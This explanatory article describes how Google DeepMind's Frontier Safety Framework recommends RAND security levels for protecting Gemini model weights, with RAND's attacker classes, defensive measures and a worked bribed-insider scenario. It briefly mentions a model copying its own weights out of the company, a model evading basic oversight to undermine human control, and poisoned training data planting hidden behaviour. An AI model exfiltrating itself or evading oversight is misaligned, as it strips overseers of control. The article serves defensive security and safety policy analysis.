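# Security levels for Gemini model weights in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

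## Why model weights are guarded, and how Google's framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how Google looks for dangerous abilities in its most capable AI models, chiefly the Gemini family, and what it plans to do if it finds them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024 and the current one, version 3.1, in April 2026. The framework deals with severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, and since April 2026 also with a tier of harm just below that. Other Google policies cover other kinds of harm.

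Part of the framework concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. For each ability it considers critical, Google recommends how well developers should guard the weights against theft. Since February 2025 it has stated these recommendations on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists weight security among the elements that twelve developers' policies share.

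### What a thief gets

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights until the model does its task well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that contains the scale, defines weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model and train it further without paying for the original training.

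Weights are also a compact target because they form a single digital artefact. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting research know-how, contrasts them with knowledge held in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, some of which can leak in a short conversation. A company can isolate the weights and lock them up, but a thief who reaches them gets all the weights at once. Copying also leaves the original file unchanged, so the owner may never learn of the theft, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work.

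Unauthorised copying of model weights out of a developer's systems is usually called exfiltration. An outside hacker or an employee might do it. The model itself could also do it if it runs as an agent with access to internal systems, and Google DeepMind counts protection against copying by the model among the benefits of its security measures.

Theft matters so much because most safeguards against misuse depend on the developer keeping the only copy of the weights. People who use a closed model send text to the company's servers and get text back, without access to its weights. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that outsiders reach its most capable models through an API, a programming interface, so that the weights stay under the company's control.

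Suppose someone wants a model's help in making a pathogen more dangerous. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline such requests, will probably stop the first attempts. If the person keeps rephrasing, monitoring software on the company's servers may flag the conversation, and staff can then close the account. If the person instead runs a stolen copy on their own machines, the company cannot monitor the requests or cut off access. The copy still has its refusal training, which is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it. The company also cannot repair the stolen copy when it later discovers a flaw in the model's safeguards.

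Google has given the same reason for guarding weights from the start. Every version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, beginning with the first in 2024, warns that once weights are out, people may be able to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's blog post on the second version, makes the slightly weaker claim that access to weights allows the removal of "most" safeguards. "Most" is probably more accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, describes safeguards that keep a model from learning dangerous material, for example by filtering it out of the training data. To get around these, a thief would have to teach the model what it never learned, which is harder than undoing its refusals, though perhaps not out of reach for a well-equipped group.

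Version 3.1 adds a second concern, that someone might alter the weights in place rather than steal them. Google DeepMind treats this as a similar danger, because a tampered model may also lose its safeguards.

Google does not apply the strongest possible protection to everything because stronger measures can slow innovation and narrow access to useful capabilities, according to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the post that launched the framework. Each measure also gets in the way of the engineers who work with weights every day. Google therefore tries to fit the protection to the danger, which requires a way to tell how dangerous a given model is.

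### From threat model to response plan

The process starts with threat modelling, in which Google's researchers identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. They then work out the minimum level of capability a model would need to cause harm through a given path, which they call a critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind defines a CCL as a level at which a model, without mitigation measures, "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

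Version 3.1 has five CCLs. Three concern misuse, meaning that a person turns the model to harmful ends:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.** The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures the addition against a world without generative AI.
- **Cyber attack.** The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.
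- **Harmful manipulation.** The model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls this one exploratory, because research on the subject is young.

The other two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D). One is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other is for a model that can fully automate the work of Google's own AI research teams. The harm here is less direct. A model that speeds up AI research could help whoever holds it build even more powerful models, and could leave society less able to manage the risks of AI. Google counts misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, among those risks.

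In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, the tracked capability level or TCL, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post Google updated when it added the tier, that TCLs should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. Google has defined two so far. One is a milder counterpart of the CBRN level. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, applies to a model that can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Google recommends a security level for each of the five CCLs but none for the two TCLs.

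Google determines where a model stands relative to these thresholds mainly through early warning evaluations, which are tests of dangerous capabilities based on scenarios from its threat modelling. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. It reassesses an updated version of the same model only if the update is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. The testers try to give the model the extra software and computing power that a determined user would, because a model tested without them can seem less capable than it is.

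For ML R&D, Google may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up its own research. Google reasons that nobody is likely to try much harder than it does to get AI research out of a model, whereas an attacker might try harder than its testers to get weapons advice out of one.

A test measures only the current version of a model, and the next version may be much stronger. Google therefore sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power. It planned to design the tests so that a model would trigger the alert before it was within one of those intervals of reaching a CCL. The second version of Google DeepMind's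 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped these numbers and said only that the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.1 ties full assessments to releases and to material gains in capability. An alert threshold may now draw on expert opinion as well as test results, so an outsider cannot always tell from a published score whether the model has crossed one.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and writes a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards for the model. But if Google judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable where a test has turned out too easy, but it also means that an alert does not by itself oblige Google to secure the weights in any particular way.

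### Security and deployment mitigations

A response plan contains two kinds of safeguards. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use and consist of safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, and detecting and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training. Security mitigations protect the weights themselves, for example by controlling which staff and systems can access them and by hardening the interfaces to unreleased models.

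Google handles deployment and security differently. For deployment, it prescribes a procedure in which staff build safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. If the model has reached a CCL, they must add a safety case, a written argument, open to assessment, that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must then accept the result before Google releases the model. For security, Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection for each CCL. It checks its protections through penetration tests, in which friendly attackers try to break in, and other assessments that it does not name. It does not require a separate safety case for the security of the weights.

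Google's security requirements also apply earlier than its deployment requirements. For a model that has reached a misuse CCL, Google requires deployment mitigations only before external release, but security must be adequate for further development as well. This makes sense because weights can be stolen before release. Until then, weight security is the main barrier between outsiders and a dangerous model that Google has trained. The timing differs less for ML R&D, because Google also requires deployment mitigations for high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research.

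At the end of the process, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The security test is met if the weights have the recommended protection or if Google "otherwise" judges their protection adequate. The second option greatly affects how binding the recommendations are.

### Four versions in two years

Google has revised the framework three times, changing its approach to weight security each time. Version 1.0 (17 May 2024) had five security levels of Google's own, from ordinary industry controls up to hardware on which people generally could not access the weights at all. Google DeepMind gave rough RAND equivalents for most of them but did not yet match levels to CCLs. In version 2.0 (4 February 2025), it replaced its own levels with RAND's and recommended one for each misuse and ML R&D capability. In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025), it extended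 the recommendations to the new manipulation CCL and included weight security in an explicit list of criteria for accepting a model's risk. In version 3.1 (17 April 2026), it raised the recommendation for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It also extended its security measures to cover tampering.

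The 2024 version of the framework covered biological threats but not yet chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and had a separate domain for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. Google removed that domain in 2025, saying its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk.

Version 3.1 was still current in early December 2026. It is first in the list of versions on Google DeepMind's website, where Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, also found no newer version in late September. Google DeepMind uses version 3.1's terms in its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose contents list has separate entries for CCL and TCL assessments.

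*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, counts Security Level 2+ as an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to anyone outside. This criticism applies especially to weight security, because hardly anyone outside Google can inspect the systems that hold the weights, whereas anyone with access to a released model can try to break its refusals. Outsiders have to judge weight security from what Google says the protection should be, how firmly it has committed to providing it, and what is known about the protection in place.

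## RAND's five security levels

Google took its scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which was meant to give AI companies and governments a common way to discuss protection. Sella Nevo and four RAND colleagues wrote it with Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. By then several AI companies had published policies that tied safeguards to a model's abilities, and these often named the attackers the safeguards were meant to stop. But they did not yet specify concrete security measures, so two companies could promise to stop the same attackers and have very different protections in mind.

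Each level on the scale describes which attackers a system is likely to stop. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop a criminal syndicate but perhaps not a foreign intelligence agency. To build the scale, RAND had to decide who might attack, what each attacker could do, and which defences would be enough.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, official documents, commercial security reports and press accounts. It relied on the interviews most heavily for the recommended defences, so these rest more on professional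 judgement than on experiment.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways of getting at weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten backup. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or leaked signals, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted employees. The report includes an attack if RAND found a real case of it, if several experts testified to cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

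The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack. RAND circulated provisional scores for comment and held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

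RAND estimates that an amateur has at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. It puts the chance at 60 to 80 per cent for a criminal syndicate and more than 80 per cent for a leading state.

The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND used a "center of mass" of opinion instead of calculating an average. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states, and more about hacking than about spies, burglars or suppliers. Their views on whether a thief could reconstruct a model's weights by sending it enough queries ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, especially if it is repeated. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts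 have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. For each attack, it found the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 and put the defence in the level meant to stop that class. It then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case others failed. Nine attacks in RAND's table score 1 for every class below the state level and higher for at least one class of state operation, although the report's text gives the number as eight and its summary as about a dozen. These attacks include planted employees, armed break-ins and the reading of signals that leak from hardware.

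### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND defines five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each class describes an operation rather than a type of person, so a capable hacking group belongs in OC2 when it launches an untargeted attack but may belong in OC3 when it spends months on one company. The figures below are rough upper limits for each class.

| Attacker class | People, time and budget | Starting advantages | Matching level |
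|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | None | **SL1:** can likely stop amateur attempts |
| **OC2:** professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | **SL2:** can likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts |
| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, significant access | **SL3:** can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
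| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, espionage and physical operations, one year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | **SL4:** can likely stop most such operations |
| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | **SL5:** could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

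The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A company that has just met SL2 may therefore be far from meeting SL3, and Google's Security Level 2+ falls between the two levels.

OC3 also includes both criminal syndicates, which have money and tools but start outside the company, and disgruntled researchers, who may have neither but already have access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. Its SL3 measures cover both threats, so a company could defend well against one and still fall short of SL3.

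OC4 and OC5 differ partly in how much a state wants the weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. SL4 could therefore be enough against a very capable government that has more pressing targets, but stop being enough if that government makes the model a top priority.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from the national security community to achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about facilities for running models. It argues that developers can already build very secure ones, though with restrictions that make them unsuitable for general use.

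What each class of attacker can do also depends on what its budget can buy. If new tools let one person with $10,000 do what once took ten professionals, a system that met SL2 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if the system hasn't changed. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially, and noted that language models were already automating personalized phishing emails.

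The scale leaves out two dangers that concern Google. All five classes describe operations by people, so none covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Some defences, such as limits on outgoing data, would also hinder such a model, but RAND's scores do not estimate how likely it is to succeed. RAND also set out to grade protection against theft, not tampering. A few measures help with both, such as regularly comparing the software that guards the weights with a trusted copy.

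RAND leaves it to others to decide how much protection a given model needs, because that depends on how dangerous the model is and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere. Google makes its own decision in its recommendations for each critical capability level.

### What changes from SL2 to SL4

Google's recommendations draw mainly on SL2, SL3 and SL4. For each level, RAND lists concrete measures that it calls a benchmark. A company at a given level should also have the measures from all lower levels. The table gives some of the main differences.

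| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | Servers only, never laptops | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Setups physically separate from the outside world, with tightly managed connections |
| **Staff access** | Relevant staff, including the full development team, using hardware security keys | Only through interfaces that make copying difficult, or on an isolated network | Through simple, specialised hardware |
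| **Limits on outgoing data** | None listed for staff with access | A cap where staff run their own code on the weights, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | A physical cap across all continuous connections, for example 5% a year |
| **Insiders** | Outside the threat model | Background checks for all staff; screening every six months for those with access | A programme comparable to US vetting of nuclear weapons personnel |
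| **Testing** | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm | Elite outside team with employee credentials and access to the code | Testers with a record against foreign intelligence services; attempts to smuggle weights out from inside |
| **Security team** | Qualified staff on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger | About 100 people, at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attacks |
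| **Independent layers of defence** | None specified | Two | Four |

SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied without gaps. Staff install security updates on their own devices within seven days and on production systems within 21. The company encrypts the weights, logs every sensitive action and searches its network for stray copies. RAND's experts largely agreed on this list.

At SL3 a company has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or by using an employee's account. Authorised staff therefore lose the ability to read the weights directly, except on an isolated network. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working:

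- Staff use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a server that can send out very little data.
- Staff work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room where guards or other controls keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

This makes research harder. RAND notes that many existing ways of working would break the rules, because popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies.

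SL3 also introduces independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if every other layer fails. Testers check each layer separately, and the company treats the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system.

At SL4 a company builds its most important protections into hardware. RAND argues that software is no longer enough because an attacker with 50 zero-days, unlike one with two, can break through monitoring programs and several layers of software in turn. The company can use cables that carry only a limited amount of data, and processors that decrypt the weights only within a protected area, which is called confidential computing. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although it was not ready for production use on AI chips in mid-2024.

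SL4 also gives the security team a veto over product decisions and requires the company to vet its investors. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the storage requirements. The experts disagreed much more about this level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### One bribed employee, three levels

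A criminal group or foreign government could offer an engineer on a model's development team money for a copy of the weights without revealing who is paying. RAND describes payments disguised as fees for trying out a new product, and cover stories that suit the target's beliefs, such as the belief that AI companies should be more open.

RAND gives bribery a score of 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Protection against bribery therefore begins at SL3 under RAND's rule for placing defences.

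At SL2, the engineer signs in from the company's network with a hardware security key. Encryption does not help much, because the engineer's account has permission to use the decrypted weights. Company rules forbid loose copies, and monitoring may find one if it stays on the network. The log also records that the engineer opened the weights. These measures may deter the engineer and help investigators, but they may not stop a copy from leaving the network. RAND acknowledges that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at this level.

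At SL3 the engineer can still run experiments, but the server sends back very little data. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte, with 16 bits for each weight. RAND advises companies to plan for a thief who keeps only four bits of each weight, since the compressed model can still work well. The engineer would then have to steal 250 gigabytes, which would take almost 21 years at RAND's example allowance of one gigabyte per researcher per month.

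The allowance gives less protection if the attacker controls many accounts. An attacker with all 50 accounts in RAND's example would need five months to steal the weights. RAND also suggests a total limit of less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, which would prevent this but leave each account with less than 17 megabytes a month. The example figures cannot all apply to a model of this size, so a company would have to work out its own.

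The engineer might instead try to make an ordinary full copy. At SL3 this needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and only a few staff have the technical ability to do it. The engineer would also need a second person's approval to change the code that limits the output. Colleagues might also notice worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had seen such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases.

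At SL4 the stranger may work for an intelligence agency, which can combine the bribe with other methods. It might use the engineer's account to plant code that exploits a zero-day and switches off the output limit. Under the SL4 measures, the limit is a physical property of the connection, so the code cannot remove it. Any change to the software that handles the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so other staff have time to notice and block it. The engineer cannot bypass the network by carrying in a storage device, because guards keep devices out and even two employees together need further approval to enter.

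These measures slow theft more than they prevent it. At RAND's example limit of 5 per cent a year, a thief who could use the whole connection would take five years to extract the 250 gigabytes. RAND warns that as little as a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, and a quarter would take only 15 months. RAND calls for more research on where to set the limit. An agency that made the theft a top priority could also recruit several employees over years, but that would be an OC5 operation, which SL4 does not aim to stop.

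### How to show that a system meets a level

Each of RAND's security levels has a goal and a benchmark. The goal of SL3, for example, is to stop OC3 attackers, and its benchmark is the list of measures that RAND estimates a system would need, at a minimum, to meet that goal. Google adopted the goals for Gemini but not the benchmarks.

RAND warns that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Companies have different systems, experts disagree about what works, and attackers find new methods. A company might reach the goal by another route, or it might implement almost every listed measure and still lose the weights because someone left a copy on a poorly protected server. RAND wanted to avoid a framework so flexible that a company can follow it and remain insecure, or so rigid that staff may complete the checklist and neglect the weaknesses of their own system.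 It therefore suggests using the benchmark as a check. A company that misses many measures, rather than just replacing a few with equivalents, probably misses the goal too.

An auditor could verify most of the benchmark directly, for example by checking whether the company caps outgoing data and by using a list of accounts to count the people who can copy the weights.

Showing that a company has met the goal is much harder, because it requires predicting how an attack would turn out. A lack of known breaches is weak evidence. RAND points out that the most capable attackers often go unnoticed for years, and national security experts told RAND that most major state operations never become public.

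Companies can learn more from a red team, a group of friendly experts who attack the system as a real adversary would. RAND recommends giving the team the system's design, its code and an employee's credentials, so that it can test what happens after the first defences fail. The system has failed if the team steals the weights, but a failed attempt is stronger evidence of security when the team's skills and resources are close to those of the attacker in question. Matching the attacker this closely is feasible for OC2 and perhaps for much of OC3. An OC4 operation involves about 100 people for a year, and a friendly team cannot lawfully threaten employees' families or use a government's power to intercept communications. For SL4 and above, a company has to combine partial tests with expert judgement.

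The evidence also has to cover every place where the company keeps the weights. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A thief needs only one copy, so strong protection for the public service does little good if researchers keep the same weights on a less secure system.

RAND did not set up a scheme to certify that companies meet its security levels. An accredited outside firm must test a system before the company considers it secure at SL2, but the firm does not award a level. The higher levels borrow from US government rules. SL3 includes the measures that defence contractors must take to protect sensitive information, SL4 includes those for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top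 secret material. RAND wants the protection in each case but does not require the official certificate. A certificate would still be useful evidence that someone had checked the ordinary controls, but the government rules cover government information in general, not the problem of letting researchers use weights that they cannot copy.

In its 2026 report on research know-how, RAND keeps the 2024 scale but renames it "weight security levels". RAND describes its newer framework as a starting point, not a permanent standard.

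Without a common test, a company that claims SL3 might mean that it aims to stop OC3 attackers, that it has put RAND's listed measures in place, or that it hired a strong outside team that failed to steal the weights. An outsider can tell which it means only if the company describes its measures, the systems they cover and the results of its tests.

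## The measures Google names for each level

Google's most concrete account of how it might protect weights dates from May 2024, when it still used its own scale of security levels. In 2025 it switched to RAND's scale and cut the account to a few general phrases. In April 2026 it added detail again, mostly for a new level, Security Level 2+.

### Google's own scale of 2024

Google DeepMind numbered the levels in its first framework from 0 to 4 and listed measures for each.

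| Google's 2024 level | Main measures | RAND equivalent, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| **0: Status quo** | Ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access control and red-team tests | None given |
| **1: Controlled access** | Locked-down storage for models; few people with access to the raw weights of the most valuable ones; development models kept apart from production models | About L3 |
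| **2: Lockdown of unilateral access** | No one outside the core research team can get at raw weights alone, unless the business needs it | About L3 to L4 |
| **3: High-trust developer environments** | Access only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging | About L4 |
| **4: Advanced protection** | People generally cannot access the weights at all; chips with confidential computing; dedicated hardware for training and serving | About L5 |

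The levels work mainly by reducing what any one person can do with the raw weights. At level 1, Google locks down the storage that holds its models and their checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. At level 2, product-team engineers can no longer fetch the weights alone, but core researchers still can. A thief who had taken over a core researcher's account might therefore be able to fetch the weights. At level 3, the thief would also need to use a hardened workstation, which logs its users' actions in more detail.

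At level 4, even the core team loses access to the weights, and two colleagues acting together generally cannot get access either. The model runs on TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that support confidential computing. Google also wanted a minimal "trusted computing base", the set of hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A smaller set is easier to defend because it has fewer places where an attacker might find a flaw.

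One of the level 1 measures deals with tampering more than theft. Google wanted each model to have a "non-forgeable lineage", a record of its origin that nobody could fake, and planned to use a software industry standard called SLSA to create it. If someone swapped an approved model for an altered one, the record should reveal the swap. RAND warns that SLSA covers how software was built and does not rule out earlier tampering with the source code. Google listed this measure almost two years before it made tampering an explicit concern of the framework.

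In the 2024 framework, Google put its own level 1 at about RAND's level 3, so "level 2" there is much stronger than "security level 2" in the 2025 versions. Google took these equivalents from an interim paper that RAND published in 2023, because the final report was not yet out, so they may not hold for RAND's final scale.

Some of Google's comparisons with RAND's levels look generous against RAND's final report. Google placed its level 2 at or above L3, but that level leaves the core research team with the direct read access that RAND's SL3 mostly removes. RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, while Google names it only at the level it compares to L5. At SL5, RAND also recommends eight independent layers of defence and, outside production use, complete isolation of the weights from other networks. Google may have had further measures in mind, since its table was only a summary.

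A larger gap was that Google DeepMind left matching the security levels to critical capability levels for future work, so an outsider could learn which measures Google was able to take but not when it thought it should take them. Google DeepMind used the security levels in only one other place, listing Security Level 2 among the safeguards against employees misusing a dangerous capability inside the company.

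### RAND's goals without RAND's measures

In 2025 Google filled that gap by recommending a RAND level for each misuse and ML R&D capability, but it stopped describing the levels in the same detail. In version 3.0, "security level N" means controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N", which covers RAND's goals and principles but expressly not its benchmarks. Google could therefore claim level 3 without capping outgoing data or limiting how many people can copy the weights, provided its other defences would probably stop a criminal syndicate or an insider.

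In place of the benchmarks, Google gives short lists of what each level "may include":

- **Level 2:** access management, authentication, physical security, protection for laptops and other devices, secure model storage, finding and managing vulnerabilities, and detecting and responding to suspicious activity.
- **Level 3:** measures in line with SL2, plus others to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving.
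- **Level 4:** measures in line with SL2 and SL3, plus isolation of the weights, stronger data centre security, further hardening of infrastructure and fewer points where an attacker could try to get in.

Some of the 2024 measures still appear here. Locked-down storage has become "secure model storage" at level 2, and the restriction on unilateral access has moved to level 3. The hardened workstations and confidential-computing chips are no longer in the text, though Google may well still use them or plan to.

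The list for level 2 is too general to identify that level. Every item on it has a weaker counterpart in RAND's SL1, the level meant for amateur attackers. At SL1, a company has antivirus software on its devices, multi-factor authentication, encrypted weights and guarded data centres. It looks for vulnerabilities at least once a year and has a security team, possibly one person, that can handle a rudimentary breach. A company that did only this could truthfully tick every item on Google's list, yet RAND would consider its system insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers".

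RAND separates SL2 from SL1 largely by how thoroughly a company carries out these measures. Google's list has no details such as SL2's hardware security keys or accredited outside testers. The phrases for levels 3 and 4 are more distinctive, but several give an aim but no method. For instance, "prevent data exfiltration" is the purpose of nearly every measure on RAND's scale.

Google has good reasons not to bind itself to RAND's lists. It expects the concrete measures to "evolve substantially" because AI security is an active area of research. RAND expected the same, especially for AI-specific measures. Google also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it can use protections that a company renting servers cannot. RAND thinks very well-resourced organisations are more likely than small ones to benefit from custom security.

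Secrecy is also a reason to withhold some details, though a limited one. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, and at SL4 it advises them to treat important details of the system as sensitive. But Google published its workstation and chip measures in 2024, and an attacker would probably gain little from reading that core researchers use hardened computers.

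The flexibility makes Google's security harder for people outside the company to judge. RAND wrote its benchmarks partly to keep companies from using the same words for very different protections, and without them that problem returns. Under the 2024 scale, an auditor or a former employee could at least have answered a plain question, such as whether anyone outside the core team can fetch the weights alone. Two honest people with the same information could disagree about whether Google has "hardened infrastructure", because that is a matter of degree.

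Google could give outsiders more information and still keep most of its flexibility. For example, it could state which of RAND's measures it applies, which it has replaced and which it considers unnecessary, without revealing how any of them work.

### What Security Level 2+ adds to SL2

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added Security Level 2+ above SL2 and removed its own list of measures for SL2. The current framework therefore names very few measures for SL2, the baseline, and readers who want to know what it involves have to consult RAND's benchmark, which Google does not adopt.

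The additions are more specific than anything in version 3.0, although Google again presents them as examples of what the level may include. The table lists them beside RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3.

| Google's example for 2+ | RAND SL2 | RAND SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated insider risk teams | None; insiders are outside the threat model | A full insider threat programme |
| Background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access | None listed | Background checks for all staff; screening every six months for those with access |
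| Review of training data for signs of tampering | None listed | None listed |
| Processing of untrusted inputs in sandboxes (isolated environments) | None listed | None listed, though a separate component screens inputs and blocks hostile ones |
| Advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm | Elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the code and an employee's credentials |
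| Proactive threat hunting | A search for weaknesses specific to the company's systems | Frequent checks for signs that an attacker has already got in |
| Incident response at all hours | Already included | Included, with a larger and more experienced team |

The insider measures are the clearest improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the independent commentary, calls the new level especially valuable at a time of growing concern about insiders. But Google's examples fall short of RAND's SL3. Google mentions background checks only for people with sensitive access and does not say whether it repeats them.

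The background checks may not be new either. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind concludes that its "baseline controls", which include background checks and access restrictions, already deal with the risk of employees using a model to cause harm, as opposed to stealing it. If background checks were already part of the baseline, 2+ partly writes down what Google was already doing. Round-the-clock incident response does not go beyond SL2.

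Of the measures Google names, red-teaming comes closest to SL3. Google wants its testers to simulate attackers up to and including advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time and often work for states. That is ambitious for a level aimed at non-state attackers. However, Google does not say whether the testers come from outside the company, what access they start with, or what happens if they reach the weights. Simulating an attack by a state-backed group is useful whatever the result, but it is evidence of protection only if the attack fails.

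Threat hunting is also a real addition. Hunters look for intruders that automatic alerts have missed, assuming, as RAND does at SL3, that someone may already be inside.

RAND's SL2 and SL3 lists have no direct equivalent of the sandboxes or the training data reviews. RAND left poisoned training data out of its list of attacks because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights, but such data could give a model hidden behaviour that serves an attacker. The two measures fit the concern with tampering added in version 3.1. Sandboxes can help against both theft and tampering, because a malicious file opened in an isolated environment is less likely to reach the systems that hold the weights.

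### What separates 2+ from SL3

The attackers Google has in mind for 2+ are almost exactly those of RAND's SL3. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders, criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies, and it is hard to think of an insider or a well-resourced non-state group that would fall outside it. If Google aimed to stop the whole class, 2+ would be the same as SL3.

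Google claims less for 2+ than RAND does for SL3. RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" these attackers, whereas Google DeepMind describes the extra measures in 2+ as "designed to address risks" from them. A measure can address a risk by making theft somewhat harder to carry out or easier to detect, even if a determined syndicate would still probably succeed. Every other level that Google recommends corresponds to a RAND level and therefore has a defined goal. Google does not estimate which attacks a 2+ system should stop, so it is hard to tell whether a system has reached that level.

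Google's examples for SL2+ consist largely of vetting people before they get access to the weights, watching for trouble and reacting quickly. At SL3, a company also limits what even trusted employees can do with the weights.

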